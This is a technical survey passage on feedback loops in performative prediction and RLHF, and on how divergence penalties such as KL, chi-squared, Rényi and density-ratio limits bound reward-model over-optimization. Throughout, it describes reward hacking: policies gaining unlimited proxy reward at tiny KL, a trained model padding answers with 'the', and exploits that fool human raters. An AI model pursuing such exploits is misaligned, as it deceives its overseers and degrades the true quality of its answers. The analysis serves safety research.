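The drawback is that the definition refers to the refits themselves, so checking it for a pair of models requires carrying out both refits, and a full check would cover every pair. Changing C also changes the refits, and therefore ε, although Zhong and colleagues call C fully controllable by the user. Their algorithm sets C to 0.49 divided by an estimate of ε from successive deployments, which can give a far lower ε than more distant pairs, as in the tenfold route to an exploit.

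With finite samples, the condition becomes 2εC < 1, and each round succeeds with a probability that depends on the sample size. If ε and the target distance from the stable model are both 0.1 and the prediction errors have standard deviation 1, the stated result requires about 38,000 data points for a 95% chance of success in each round, regardless of the number of features. This result's proof does not establish that advantage over the W1 theorem, which needed a sample that grew exponentially with the number of features. The proof applies the central limit theorem to a direction u that depends on the same sample, but that theorem covers only quantities fixed in advance.

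In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues used records of 440 Taiwanese companies, half of them bankrupt. They simulated a response in which companies alter 85 of 95 features to look solvent and some bankrupt companies recover. As the response grew stronger, their method's accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, while that of the best of six other methods fell from 80% to 74%.

The evidence on stability is weaker. The experiment measures stability by the cosine of the angle between successive models, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On a synthetic dataset of two rings, the average cosine stayed above 0.98, but on the company data it fell from 0.79 to 0.51 (an angle of about 59 degrees) as the response strengthened. These averages exclude the first 20 rounds, so the loop had still not settled after that point, even though the algorithm set C to satisfy the condition for convergence.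 Random label changes among only 440 companies may explain part of the movement. The neural network used for comparison had cosines close to zero, but networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, so the cosine is a poor measure of the network's stability.

### Exploits that leave the errors unchanged

Suppose a classifier of this kind marks answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and a policy produces an exploit it never produced before. If people accept the exploit and the refitted classifier gives it a margin of 2, the exploit adds nothing to S. If it replaces answers that also had margins above 1, S stays the same whether the exploit makes up 1% of answers or all of them. So S can stay unchanged even when TV is 1 and χ² is infinite.

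This is the right result for convergence, because the classifier has no error to correct and refitting will not change it. But if people accepted the exploit because it fooled them, S does not reflect the harm. If people reject the exploit, its label is −1, its margin is negative and it does count. With the radial basis function kernel, an exploit with a 1% share can add at most 0.01 to the change in S, however harmful it is.

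Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, track a single statistic chosen in advance, such as the share of a model's texts that are toxic. In their setting, each round adds m examples that people labelled and k examples that the latest model labelled, and the distribution of inputs never changes. They call a training method consistently calibrated with error δ if the expected value of the statistic for the model's predictions is always within δ of its value in the training data. It can then never drift from its original value by more than

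δ(m + k)/m.

This limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 10δ if they label a tenth.

They illustrate calibration with photographs of women, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing to show which are which. A model that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, so its δ is ⅓. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time has a δ of zero. In their experiments with generated text, toxicity and repetition grew less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most probable text. A policy optimized against a reward model is unlikely to have a small δ, because optimization moves it away from the distribution of its training data.

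The theorem also bounds only the chosen statistic. For example, a toxicity measure stays the same if the policy begins to give polite but false answers. The theorem also does not show that the model itself converges.

### Regret and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allow any distribution map, including discontinuous ones, but use a weaker notion of stability. The developer draws a model at random from a mixture for each case instead of deploying a single model, and the data come from the distribution that the drawn model produces. The mixture is stable up to ε if no single model would have had an average loss more than ε lower on the resulting data.

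The proof relies on regret, a standard measure in online learning. In each round t, a learner chooses a model θₜ and then sees a data point zₜ. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − the minimum over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A no-regret learner keeps this sum growing more slowly than T, even against an adversary who picks zₜ after seeing θₜ, so the bound also holds when zₜ comes from a population that reacts to θₜ. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer deploys θ₁ to θ_T in turn, the mixture that gives each equal weight is stable up to Regret/T.

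The remaining step is to get from single data points to whole distributions. For a fixed competing model θ*, the true excess loss in round t is the average of ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*) over D(θₜ), and the observed excess is the same difference at the single point zₜ. The learner chooses θₜ before zₜ appears, so the gap between the observed and true excess has mean zero given the past. These gaps form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has mean zero. The expected total of the true excesses is therefore at most the regret.

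This argument compares zₜ only with the distribution it came from. It never compares D(θₜ) with D(θₜ₊₁), so no distance between distributions enters.

The known regret bounds then give the rates in the table, where G is the largest length of the loss gradient, W is the width of the set of allowed models, d is the number of parameters, and α measures a weaker kind of curvature that squared and logistic loss have.

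| Loss | Learner | Mixture is stable up to | Rounds for 0.01, if all constants are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | 1.5GW/√T | 22,500 |
| γ-strongly convex | Gradient descent, or refitting on all past data | G²(1 + log T)/(2γT) | About 340 |
| Squared or logistic | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | 2(1/α + GW)d log T/T | About 3,200 |

These bounds hold on average over many runs. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo add an error term that shrinks only like 1/√T.

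Thousands of deployments are too many for most developers. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* reduces the number to about d log(1/ε), up to constants and further logarithmic factors, by collecting many data points from each deployment. With d = 10 parameters and ε = 0.01, d log(1/ε) is 46. If the loss is convex, the average gradient at a deployed model identifies a half-space of models whose average loss is no lower than the deployed model's on the data its deployment produces. The algorithm discards that half-space and deploys a model from the remaining region. Once that region is tiny, every alternative model improves at most slightly on at least one deployed model, and an offline calculation finds weights that make a mixture of the deployed models nearly stable against all alternatives.

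### Data that jump as θ crosses ½

The earlier example in which all the data equal 0 or all equal 1 has no single stable model. Farina and Perdomo use a version in which the data equal 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 if θ is larger. Such jumps occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

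Refitting on the latest data alternates between models 0 and 1, each with a squared error of 1. Over the whole run, half the data are 0 and half are 1, and the fixed model ½ would have an average loss of ¼. Regret therefore grows by ¾ per round, and the mixture of these models is not stable.

Refitting on all past data gives the average of everything seen so far. If the first model is ½, the sequence is

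½, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, …

The models in odd rounds are exactly ½, and those in even rounds approach ½ from above. After 1,000 rounds the total regret is about 2.4, so the equal mixture of all 1,000 models is stable up to 0.0024. (The formula in the paper puts every model at or below ½. That must be a slip, since all the data would then sit at 1 and the best fit would be 1.)

In the long run, the mixture resembles an equal mixture of ½ and ½ + δ for a small δ. Under the model ½, the data are at 1 and the loss is ¼. Under ½ + δ, the data are at 0 and the loss is (½ + δ)². The average loss is ¼ + δ/2 + δ²/2. The best fixed model on these data is ½, with a loss of ¼, so the mixture is stable up to δ/2 + δ²/2, or about 0.005 when δ = 0.01. We can make δ as small as we like, but at δ = 0 all the data are at 1 and the mixture is no longer stable.

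The mixture can't be replaced by its mean, ½ + δ/2. Deploying that model alone puts all the data at 0, where its loss is about ¼ and model 0's would be zero.

### Why a single stable model is harder to find

A stable model exists if the data respond continuously, the loss is strongly convex, and the set of allowed models is convex and bounded. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding one is computationally hard when εβ/γ, the contraction factor in the W1 theorem, is slightly above 1. A factor of about 1.07 is enough to make it hard to find a model that is stable up to 0.001.

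A stable mixture avoids the problem, but is a weaker goal, because none of its models has to be the best fit to the data that results from deploying it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives an example in which deploying a model θ between 0 and 1 puts the data at ⅔θ, and the loss is half the squared error. Ordinary refitting converges to 0, where the loss is zero. A mixture that deploys 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise is also exactly stable, but its average loss is 1/24 and its mean, ¾, is not stable.

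The same paper introduces a stricter condition that rules out this mixture. The condition replaces the difference in loss between a deployed model and a competitor with a linear estimate based on the gradient. When εβ/γ is at most 1, the mean of any mixture that meets this condition is itself a stable model. The few-deployment algorithm can produce such mixtures, so it also finds a single stable model in the range where W1 guarantees one. That range includes εβ/γ = 1, where ordinary refitting may cycle.

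### What the theorem still assumes

The learner must be able to achieve low regret, which in practice means that the loss is convex in the model's parameters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives an example in which a nonconvex loss makes low regret impossible. Each model is a number θ between 0 and 1, deploying it produces the data point z = θ, and the loss of any model θ′ on z is 1 − (z − θ′)². Every model then has the largest possible loss on its own data, and models further away do better. Against any mixture of models, the fixed models 0 and 1 do better by at least ¼ on average, so at least one of them beats the mixture by that much. Randomizing doesn't help, because the data respond to the model actually drawn.

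Most reward models do not have convex losses, but developers could still measure the regret of a particular run. If the regret were low, the martingale argument would support stability for that run. However, measuring it would require finding the best fixed network in hindsight, and developers who compared against a worse network would underestimate the regret.

The bounds also depend on G, the largest gradient over all data points that could appear. In the earlier example where the correct prediction in an unseen region is H, G is about H. The strongly convex bound requires about 340 rounds for an accuracy of 0.01 when H = 1, and about 8.5 million when H = 100. The number of rounds therefore depends on how wrong the model can be in the new region, even though the proof uses no distance between the old region and the new one.

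The theorem also assumes that people respond to the model drawn for them, not to the mixture. This assumption fits students who receive help after a prediction, but it fits loan applicants less well if they prepare their applications before the bank draws a model, because they would then respond to the mixture.

Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on every earlier deployment, for example when RLHF continues training from the last round's policy. The extended theorem compares the models with the best fixed model on the data that the run produced. It doesn't guarantee that the same models would do well if the developer deployed them again, because the history would be different.

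### Stable mixtures with bad outcomes

As in the coin example, a stable model need not be the best one to deploy. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can be stable and perfectly calibrated yet have the highest possible loss on the data it causes. For example, an event might happen with exactly the probability the model predicts. A prediction of ½ is then correct on average, and it is stable because no other prediction would do better on the resulting outcomes. But its squared error is ¼, the largest possible here, while a prediction of 0 or 1 would always come true.

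The one-dimensional loop behaves similarly. Suppose the data sit at 1.5θ without noise and θ must lie between −8 and 8. Deploying 8 puts the data at 12, and the closest allowed model to 12 is 8. So 8 is stable with a squared error of 16, although deploying 0 would give zero error. A learner that starts at 8 stays there and has no regret.

In RLHF, if a policy only produces an exploit that people approve of, a reward model that predicts their approval has no error to correct.

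An exploit can also persist when people recognize it. In the example with the jump, let θ be the score that a reward model gives to one style of answer, and let the data be people's ratings. If the score is at most ½, the policy uses the style only where it helps, and people rate those answers 1. If the score is higher, the policy uses the style everywhere, and people rate the answers 0. The nearly stable mixture has a score slightly above ½ half the time, so half of its deployments produce the exploit, as many as under plain refitting. A developer who always deployed a score of ½ would never see the exploit and would have the same loss of ¼. But the best fit to the resulting ratings is a score of 1, so the next refit would bring the exploit back.

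## How bad the loss can be on outputs never sampled

A distance between distributions limits average loss only if we also know something about the loss itself. Each distance requires a different fact about the loss, and some of these facts concern outputs nobody has seen, so this is where the arguments for the different distances first conflict.

Let h be the loss, Q the old distribution and P the new one.

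| Measure | Loss it controls | Limit on the rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Changes by at most L per unit of ground distance | L × W1 |
| TV | Lies between a and b | (b − a) × TV |
| χ²(P‖Q) | Has finite variance under Q | √χ² × standard deviation under Q |
| KL(P‖Q) | Has a light upper tail under Q | (KL + log of the average of exp(λ(h − mean)) under Q)/λ, for any λ > 0 |
| M(P‖Q) | Is never negative and has a known mean under Q | (M − 1) × mean under Q |

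The first three limits are the ones behind the convergence results for W1, TV and χ².

### Why KL divergence needs light tails

KL is the divergence that developers usually limit in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents a KL penalty against a reference policy as the typical form of RLHF. The limit in the table comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any function f:

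average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q).

We can prove this by multiplying each old probability q(z) by exp(f(z)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which gives a new distribution Q_f. KL(P‖Q_f) expands to the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, and a KL divergence is never negative. Setting f = λ(h − mean) and dividing by λ gives the limit in the table.

If h is normal under Q with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is λ²σ²/2, and with the best λ the rise is at most σ√(2KL). If the loss lies between a and b, the logarithm is at most λ²(b − a)²/8, and the rise is at most (b − a)√(KL/2). Combining Pinsker's inequality with the TV bound gives the same bound for this case.

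A loss h has a light upper tail if exp(λh) has a finite average for some positive λ. If the average is infinite for every positive λ, the tail is heavy and the formula gives no bound.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this failure is real and not a weakness of the formula. If rewards for the base policy's answers have a heavy upper tail, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average reward above the target.

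The proof constructs such a policy. Take all the answers with rewards above a high threshold t, and let F(t) be their total probability under the base policy. Raise that total to c/t, where c is a constant, and scale down all other answers slightly. Each answer in the group is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/F(t)).

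With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so KL goes to zero as t increases, however large c is.

For example, let the reward tail be F(t) = 1/t³ and let c = 100. With t = 10⁶, the policy gives an answer from the group once in 10,000 times, which raises the average reward by about 150 with a KL of about 0.003. With t = 10⁹, the average reward rises by the same amount, but KL is below 0.000005. If the tail is exponential instead, with F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, raising the average reward by 100 this way requires a KL of about 100 nats. When rewards have a light tail, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is finite and shrinks to zero as KL does, so no policy can gain much reward at a very small KL.

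The construction works for language models because a model generates its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore choose the token probabilities to produce any distribution over answers.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U as the true value V plus an error X. If V has light tails and X has a heavy one, the policy above can gain unlimited proxy reward while its average true value stays close to that of the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization loses all its benefit, not that the answers become harmful. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so if harm had a heavy tail under the base policy, a policy with almost no KL divergence from it could cause unlimited average harm.

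Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues state that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Their printed proof is circular, but there is a short direct one. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by exp(U/β), where U = V + X. Because V and X are independent, this changes the distribution of V only by the factor exp(V/β), which favours higher and higher values as β shrinks. The argument requires exp(U/β) to have a finite average for every β, so the tails must be lighter than exponential.

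Independence between error and true value is a strong assumption. Suppose the true value V is normal with variance 1, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Almost all of the highest proxy scores then come from errors. If we select for those scores, the average true value levels off at 1 instead of growing. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but higher values of V within the range remain more likely to pass the threshold. They suspect that dependence between error and value explains why over-optimization occurs even when a reward model's scores look light-tailed.

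The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but training may not find them. To test whether it would, Kwa and colleagues deliberately gave the proxy a heavy-tailed error by adding a bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on this proxy and adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold KL near 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable. Later, the model filled its answers with "the" and the proxy reward passed 10⁹.

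Clipping the reward would have prevented this, but it can introduce its own error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward counted that loss the same as a moderate one.

### How large reward-model errors are in practice

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word fragments with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous.

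Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for the chat model. The chat model's log-probability of producing it was −1,339.7. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model has a KL divergence of

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats,

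and gains only 0.01 × 2.57 ≈ 0.026 in reward. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could choose at random from the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's answers, which would gain far more.

This is good evidence that that particular exploit requires a large KL. The KL is large because the policy has to produce one exact string. If many variants of a trick work equally well, the policy can spread its probability over them, and KL depends on their combined probability under the old policy. If that were 10⁻¹², using the trick 1% of the time would give a KL of only 0.22 nats, as in shift A.

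The tests date from 2024 and cover the scores of two fairly small models. They did not measure errors directly, and they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy with a KL penalty to exploit weaknesses in a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, the upper tail of the model's scores became heavier than normal. A light tail under ordinary sampling may therefore not last once an optimizer starts searching.

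Other recent measurements show that errors grow with distance from the training data, but not how large the worst errors are. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run that optimized a policy against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). On medical questions unlike those in training, the policy's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

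Staying near the training data may not prevent such errors. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures how far a policy's answers lie from the reward model's training data in the model's internal representation. Policies trained with a stronger penalty produced answers closer to that data, but several reward models disagreed more about those answers, which is only an indirect sign of error.

### Divergences between KL and the maximum density ratio

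Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives large density ratios more weight. The Rényi divergence of order k is

D_k(P‖Q) = log(average of (p/q)ᵏ under Q)/(k − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order k never decreases as k rises. It approaches the KL divergence as k approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at k = 2, and approaches log M as k goes to infinity, where M is the largest probability ratio between the two distributions.

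The order k of a divergence determines which losses it can control. By Hölder's inequality, a finite D_k limits the average of any loss whose k/(k − 1)-th power has a finite average under Q. That power is 2 for χ² and 1 for the maximum density ratio. As k approaches 1, the power goes to infinity, which is why KL can't control heavy tails. In the earlier example with F(t) = 1/t³, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.87. Keeping χ² below 1 therefore limits the rise in average reward to 0.87, whereas a KL limit of 0.003 allows a rise of 150.

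The penalties also produce different policies. With a Rényi penalty of order k, the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by (reward − threshold) raised to the power 1/(k − 1), instead of by an exponential of the reward. It gives zero probability to answers whose reward is below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model, using a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true value. To make the rewards heavy-tailed, they raised the small model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

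The penalty weight was the same for every order. A higher order never gives a smaller divergence, so it penalizes the same policy at least as much. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty that stopped the policy from moving as far. Comparing the orders at equal proxy reward over the whole range would separate this effect from that of the order itself.

### Quantilizers and the maximum density ratio

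The density-ratio bound takes one line to prove. For any cost h that is never negative,

average of h under P = Σ (p(z)/q(z)) × q(z)h(z) ≤ M × (average of h under Q).

If no output becomes more than ten times as common, the average of any nonnegative loss can become at most ten times as large. We don't need to know which outputs have high losses, how high those losses are, or whether anyone has seen those outputs.

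Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a kind of agent with this property, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and chooses at random from a top fraction of them. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of a base distribution that reflects how likely a human is to take each action. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth makes each action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. For the top hundredth, the factor is 100.

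Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any policy with this guarantee. A policy can meet the guarantee for every possible cost only if it makes no action more than ten times as likely. If it made one action eleven times as likely, a cost that falls only on that action would rise elevenfold. The quantilizer is the best policy within this limit because it makes the highest-ranked actions ten times as likely until their probabilities sum to 1.

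MIRI notes that the result depends heavily on the base distribution. Limiting expected harm to ten times the base level helps little if ordinary actions already carry large expected harms that equally large benefits happen to offset, because the quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. If the base policy is a language model trained on internet text, it may already produce seriously harmful answers at a noticeable rate.

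Repeated choices also cause a problem because the factors multiply. A model that quantilizes each word fragment separately, choosing from the top half each time, can make a particular 100-fragment answer 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. Quantilizing whole answers avoids this within an answer, but the factors still multiply across a series of answers if the harm depends on their combination. Ordinary training also causes large changes in density ratios. If it makes each fragment of a 200-fragment answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

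Limiting the loss doesn't guarantee a benefit either. A quantilizer chooses at random from the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues find that if the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen outputs returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises.

A related method, best-of-N, draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It makes no output more than N times as likely, so the bound holds with M = N. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the true value kept rising with N. In most of the simulations with heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an N of about 100 to 1,000 and then fell.

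### A χ² penalty on poorly covered answers

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the right penalty because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the base policy to a new one. For any policy,

average size of the error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under the base policy.

The χ² bound on losses can be applied to the reward model's error. Training data can reduce this error under the base policy, because the comparisons come from that policy. With KL, a small error under the base policy is not enough by itself to give such a guarantee.

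With a penalty of weight β and true rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the old policy. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues use, which adds half of χ² to KL, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two factors are about 5 × 10⁸ and 21. An exploit that had probability 10⁻¹² under the old policy could rise to about 0.0005 under KL, but to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ under the combined penalty.

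They illustrate the difference with an example in which the data do not cover the answers that matter. The base policy chooses among four answers. Half the time it gives a safe answer, worth ½. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. The fourth answer takes up the remaining probability and is worth 0.

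With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison. The data then give no reason to prefer either one, and the fitted reward model may give the worthless answer a score of 1. Working out the optimal policies in that case gives:

| Penalty | β | Safe answer | Worthless rare answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL, best β | About 0.14 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
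| KL and χ² | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.497 |

No value of β makes the KL penalty work well here. If β is small, the policy can exploit the error, and if β is large, the policy leaves too much probability on the common worthless answer. The combined penalty can use a small β without making the rare answer common.

Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-preference optimization, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of each answer's density ratio, and the new method adds the ratio itself. They prove that, with a suitable regularization strength β, the trained policy falls short of any alternative policy by at most order √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is the alternative's divergence from the base policy and n is the number of comparisons. The guarantee is strong for alternatives that the data cover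 well. But if an alternative always gives an answer that the base policy produces once in 10¹² samples, 1 + χ² is 10¹² and the bound is too large to be useful.

In an experiment on summarizing online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, an AI judge compared the summaries with a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χ²-preference optimization, win rate | DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
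| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO matched the new method to well within the margin of error. The χ² penalty mainly helped when the developer trained for too long or set β too low. That is still useful, since developers may not know in advance which settings are safe.

The theory assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R, even for answers that nobody has rated, and that the class of reward models includes the correct one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and it measures the reward model's error on data from the reference policy. These results cover the case where the reward model scores a worthless answer as excellent, but not the case where an answer's harm is far outside the assumed range.

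### When one rare output causes all the harm

Suppose one output causes harm H and all others cause none. Its probability rises from q to α, and the other outputs become slightly rarer in equal proportion. The average harm then rises by about αH. The χ² bound gives the same figure, as it did for shift A, and so does the bound for the maximum density ratio:

M × mean ≈ (α/q) × qH = αH.

Both are as tight as they could be. With the values from shift A, q = 10⁻¹² and α = 0.01, every measure can give roughly the right answer:

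| Measure | Value | What we need to know about the harm | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.01 × average distance to the output | Its steepness, H divided by the distance to the nearest old output | 0.01H × average distance/nearest distance |
| TV | 0.01 | Its range, H | 0.01H |
| KL | 0.22 | The average of exp(λh) under the old policy | 0.01H, at the best λ |
| χ² | 10⁸ | Its standard deviation under the old policy, 10⁻⁶H | 0.01H |
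| M | 10¹⁰ | Its mean under the old policy, 10⁻¹²H | 0.01H |

The quantities in the third column are hard to estimate. As with the estimate of χ² from old answers, a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly miss the harmful output. Developers would need about 3 × 10¹² answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which would take more than 8,000 years at a million answers a day. In any feasible sample, the mean and standard deviation of the harm are both zero. With those estimates, the χ² and density-ratio bounds give a limit of zero, whether H is 1 or a billion.

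A statistical margin of error doesn't fix this. After 2,000 harmless answers, we can be 95% confident that harmful ones have a total probability below about 0.0015, but we learn nothing about H. If we know from elsewhere that H is at most 10, the mean harm is at most 0.015. Multiplying that by M gives a limit of 150 million, while TV gives a limit of 0.1 from the same cap. TV is therefore the better measure for this shift if we have a cap on the harm. If we don't, we can't get the numbers that χ² and M require from the old sample.

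Limiting the density ratio in advance is different from measuring it afterwards. A developer who keeps M below 10 can promise that average harm will be at most ten times its old level without estimating that level. This is valuable if people already accept the risks of the base policy. The other measures do not support such a promise. The table shows how far the harmful output's probability can rise when each measure has a limit of 0.01:

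| Limit | Highest new probability, from 10⁻¹² | Increase in average harm |
|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 | 10¹⁰ times |
| KL ≤ 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁸ times |
| χ² ≤ 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 times |
| M ≤ 1.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² | 1.01 times |

W1 is missing because how much it restricts the probability of a harmful output depends on the ground distance. If the harmful output is very close to ordinary ones, a W1 limit of 0.01 may allow the policy to produce it every time.

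Testing 2,000 answers from the new policy before release would reveal the exploit in shift A, but probably not a much rarer one. If the new policy produced an exploit with probability α = 10⁻⁶, the test would miss it 99.8% of the time, but a system that gives a million answers a day would produce it about once a day. TV would be only 10⁻⁶ and KL about 0.00001, while χ² would be 1 and M would be a million.

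A strict limit on M also severely restricts good outputs that were rare under the base policy. If the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a policy with M = 10 solves it at most once in 100,000. To solve it half the time, M must be at least 500,000, and that limit would also let a harmful output become 500,000 times as common.

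## Comparing actions or the situations they lead to

A policy that acts many times partly determines the situations it will face later. We can compare two such policies by the actions they choose in each situation, or by how often they reach each situation. Which of these we compare can matter more than whether we use TV or KL.

### A 1% change repeated 100 times

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. At each step it can choose a safe action or a bad one, and the bad action leads to a state it can never leave. The base policy chooses the bad action once in a million steps, and the new policy chooses it 1% of the time. The TV distance between their action distributions at each step is about 0.01. But the new policy avoids the bad state for all 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it gets stuck about 63% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the base policy.

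An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends in each situation. Over the 100 steps, the new policy spends about 37% of its time in the bad state, and the base policy about 0.005%.

| Measure | Actions at one step, before getting stuck | States over all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| KL | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| χ² | 100 | 2,700 |

Comparing states instead of actions multiplies both TV and KL by more than 35, while using KL instead of TV multiplies the distance between actions by only 8.

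If the TV between two policies' actions is at most α in every situation, the TV between the situations they reach after T steps is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ in any environment. To see why, suppose one agent follows each policy and the two share their random choices so that they act alike as often as possible. They are still in the same situation after T steps with probability at least (1 − α)ᵀ. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives a slightly looser limit by adding each turn's change in actions to the difference that already exists. Over 100 steps with α = 0.01, that sum is 1, the maximum possible TV. To guarantee a final TV below 0.01, developers would have to keep the TV between actions below about 0.0001 at every step.

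This also affects refitting loops, where the training data come from the situations a policy reaches. If changing the model by one unit changes each action distribution by 0.02 in TV, the TV-sensitivity of the final situation can be as high as 2. A loop can therefore look safe when we compare actions and still fail the condition for convergence.

Many real mistakes are easier to recover from. *PivotOPD* (2026) traces failed runs of language-model agents to an early mistake, but finds that the agents can often still succeed if they are guided over the next few turns. If the agent in the example had a 10% chance of leaving the bad state at each step, it would end up there about 9% of the time instead of 63%.

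A large change in actions can also leave the situations unchanged. If an agent switches from one command to another that has the same effect on a computer, the TV between its action distributions can be 1 while the distribution of states stays the same. An occupancy measure over pairs of states and actions would still change.

### Occupancy and average reward

For a task with no fixed end, the usual definition is

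μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × P(the policy is in state s at step t and takes action a),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. (This γ has nothing to do with strong convexity.) The policy's discounted average reward is then the average of the reward R(s, a) under μ. The limits on average loss in the previous section therefore apply directly when P and Q are occupancy measures. They don't apply when P and Q are action distributions in a single state.

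Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that maximizing reward minus a divergence is equivalent to maximizing reward while an adversary changes the rewards within certain limits. With a KL penalty on actions, these limits weight each state by how often the new policy visits it. The formulas imply that the adversary then can't lower the policy's average reward by changing the rewards for all actions in a state equally. With a KL penalty on occupancy, the limits weight each state by how often the base policy visits it, so the adversary can make a state that the base policy rarely visits much worse while staying within them. The bad state in the example is bad whatever the agent does there, so only the occupancy penalty guards against it.

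### When a proxy gain implies a true gain

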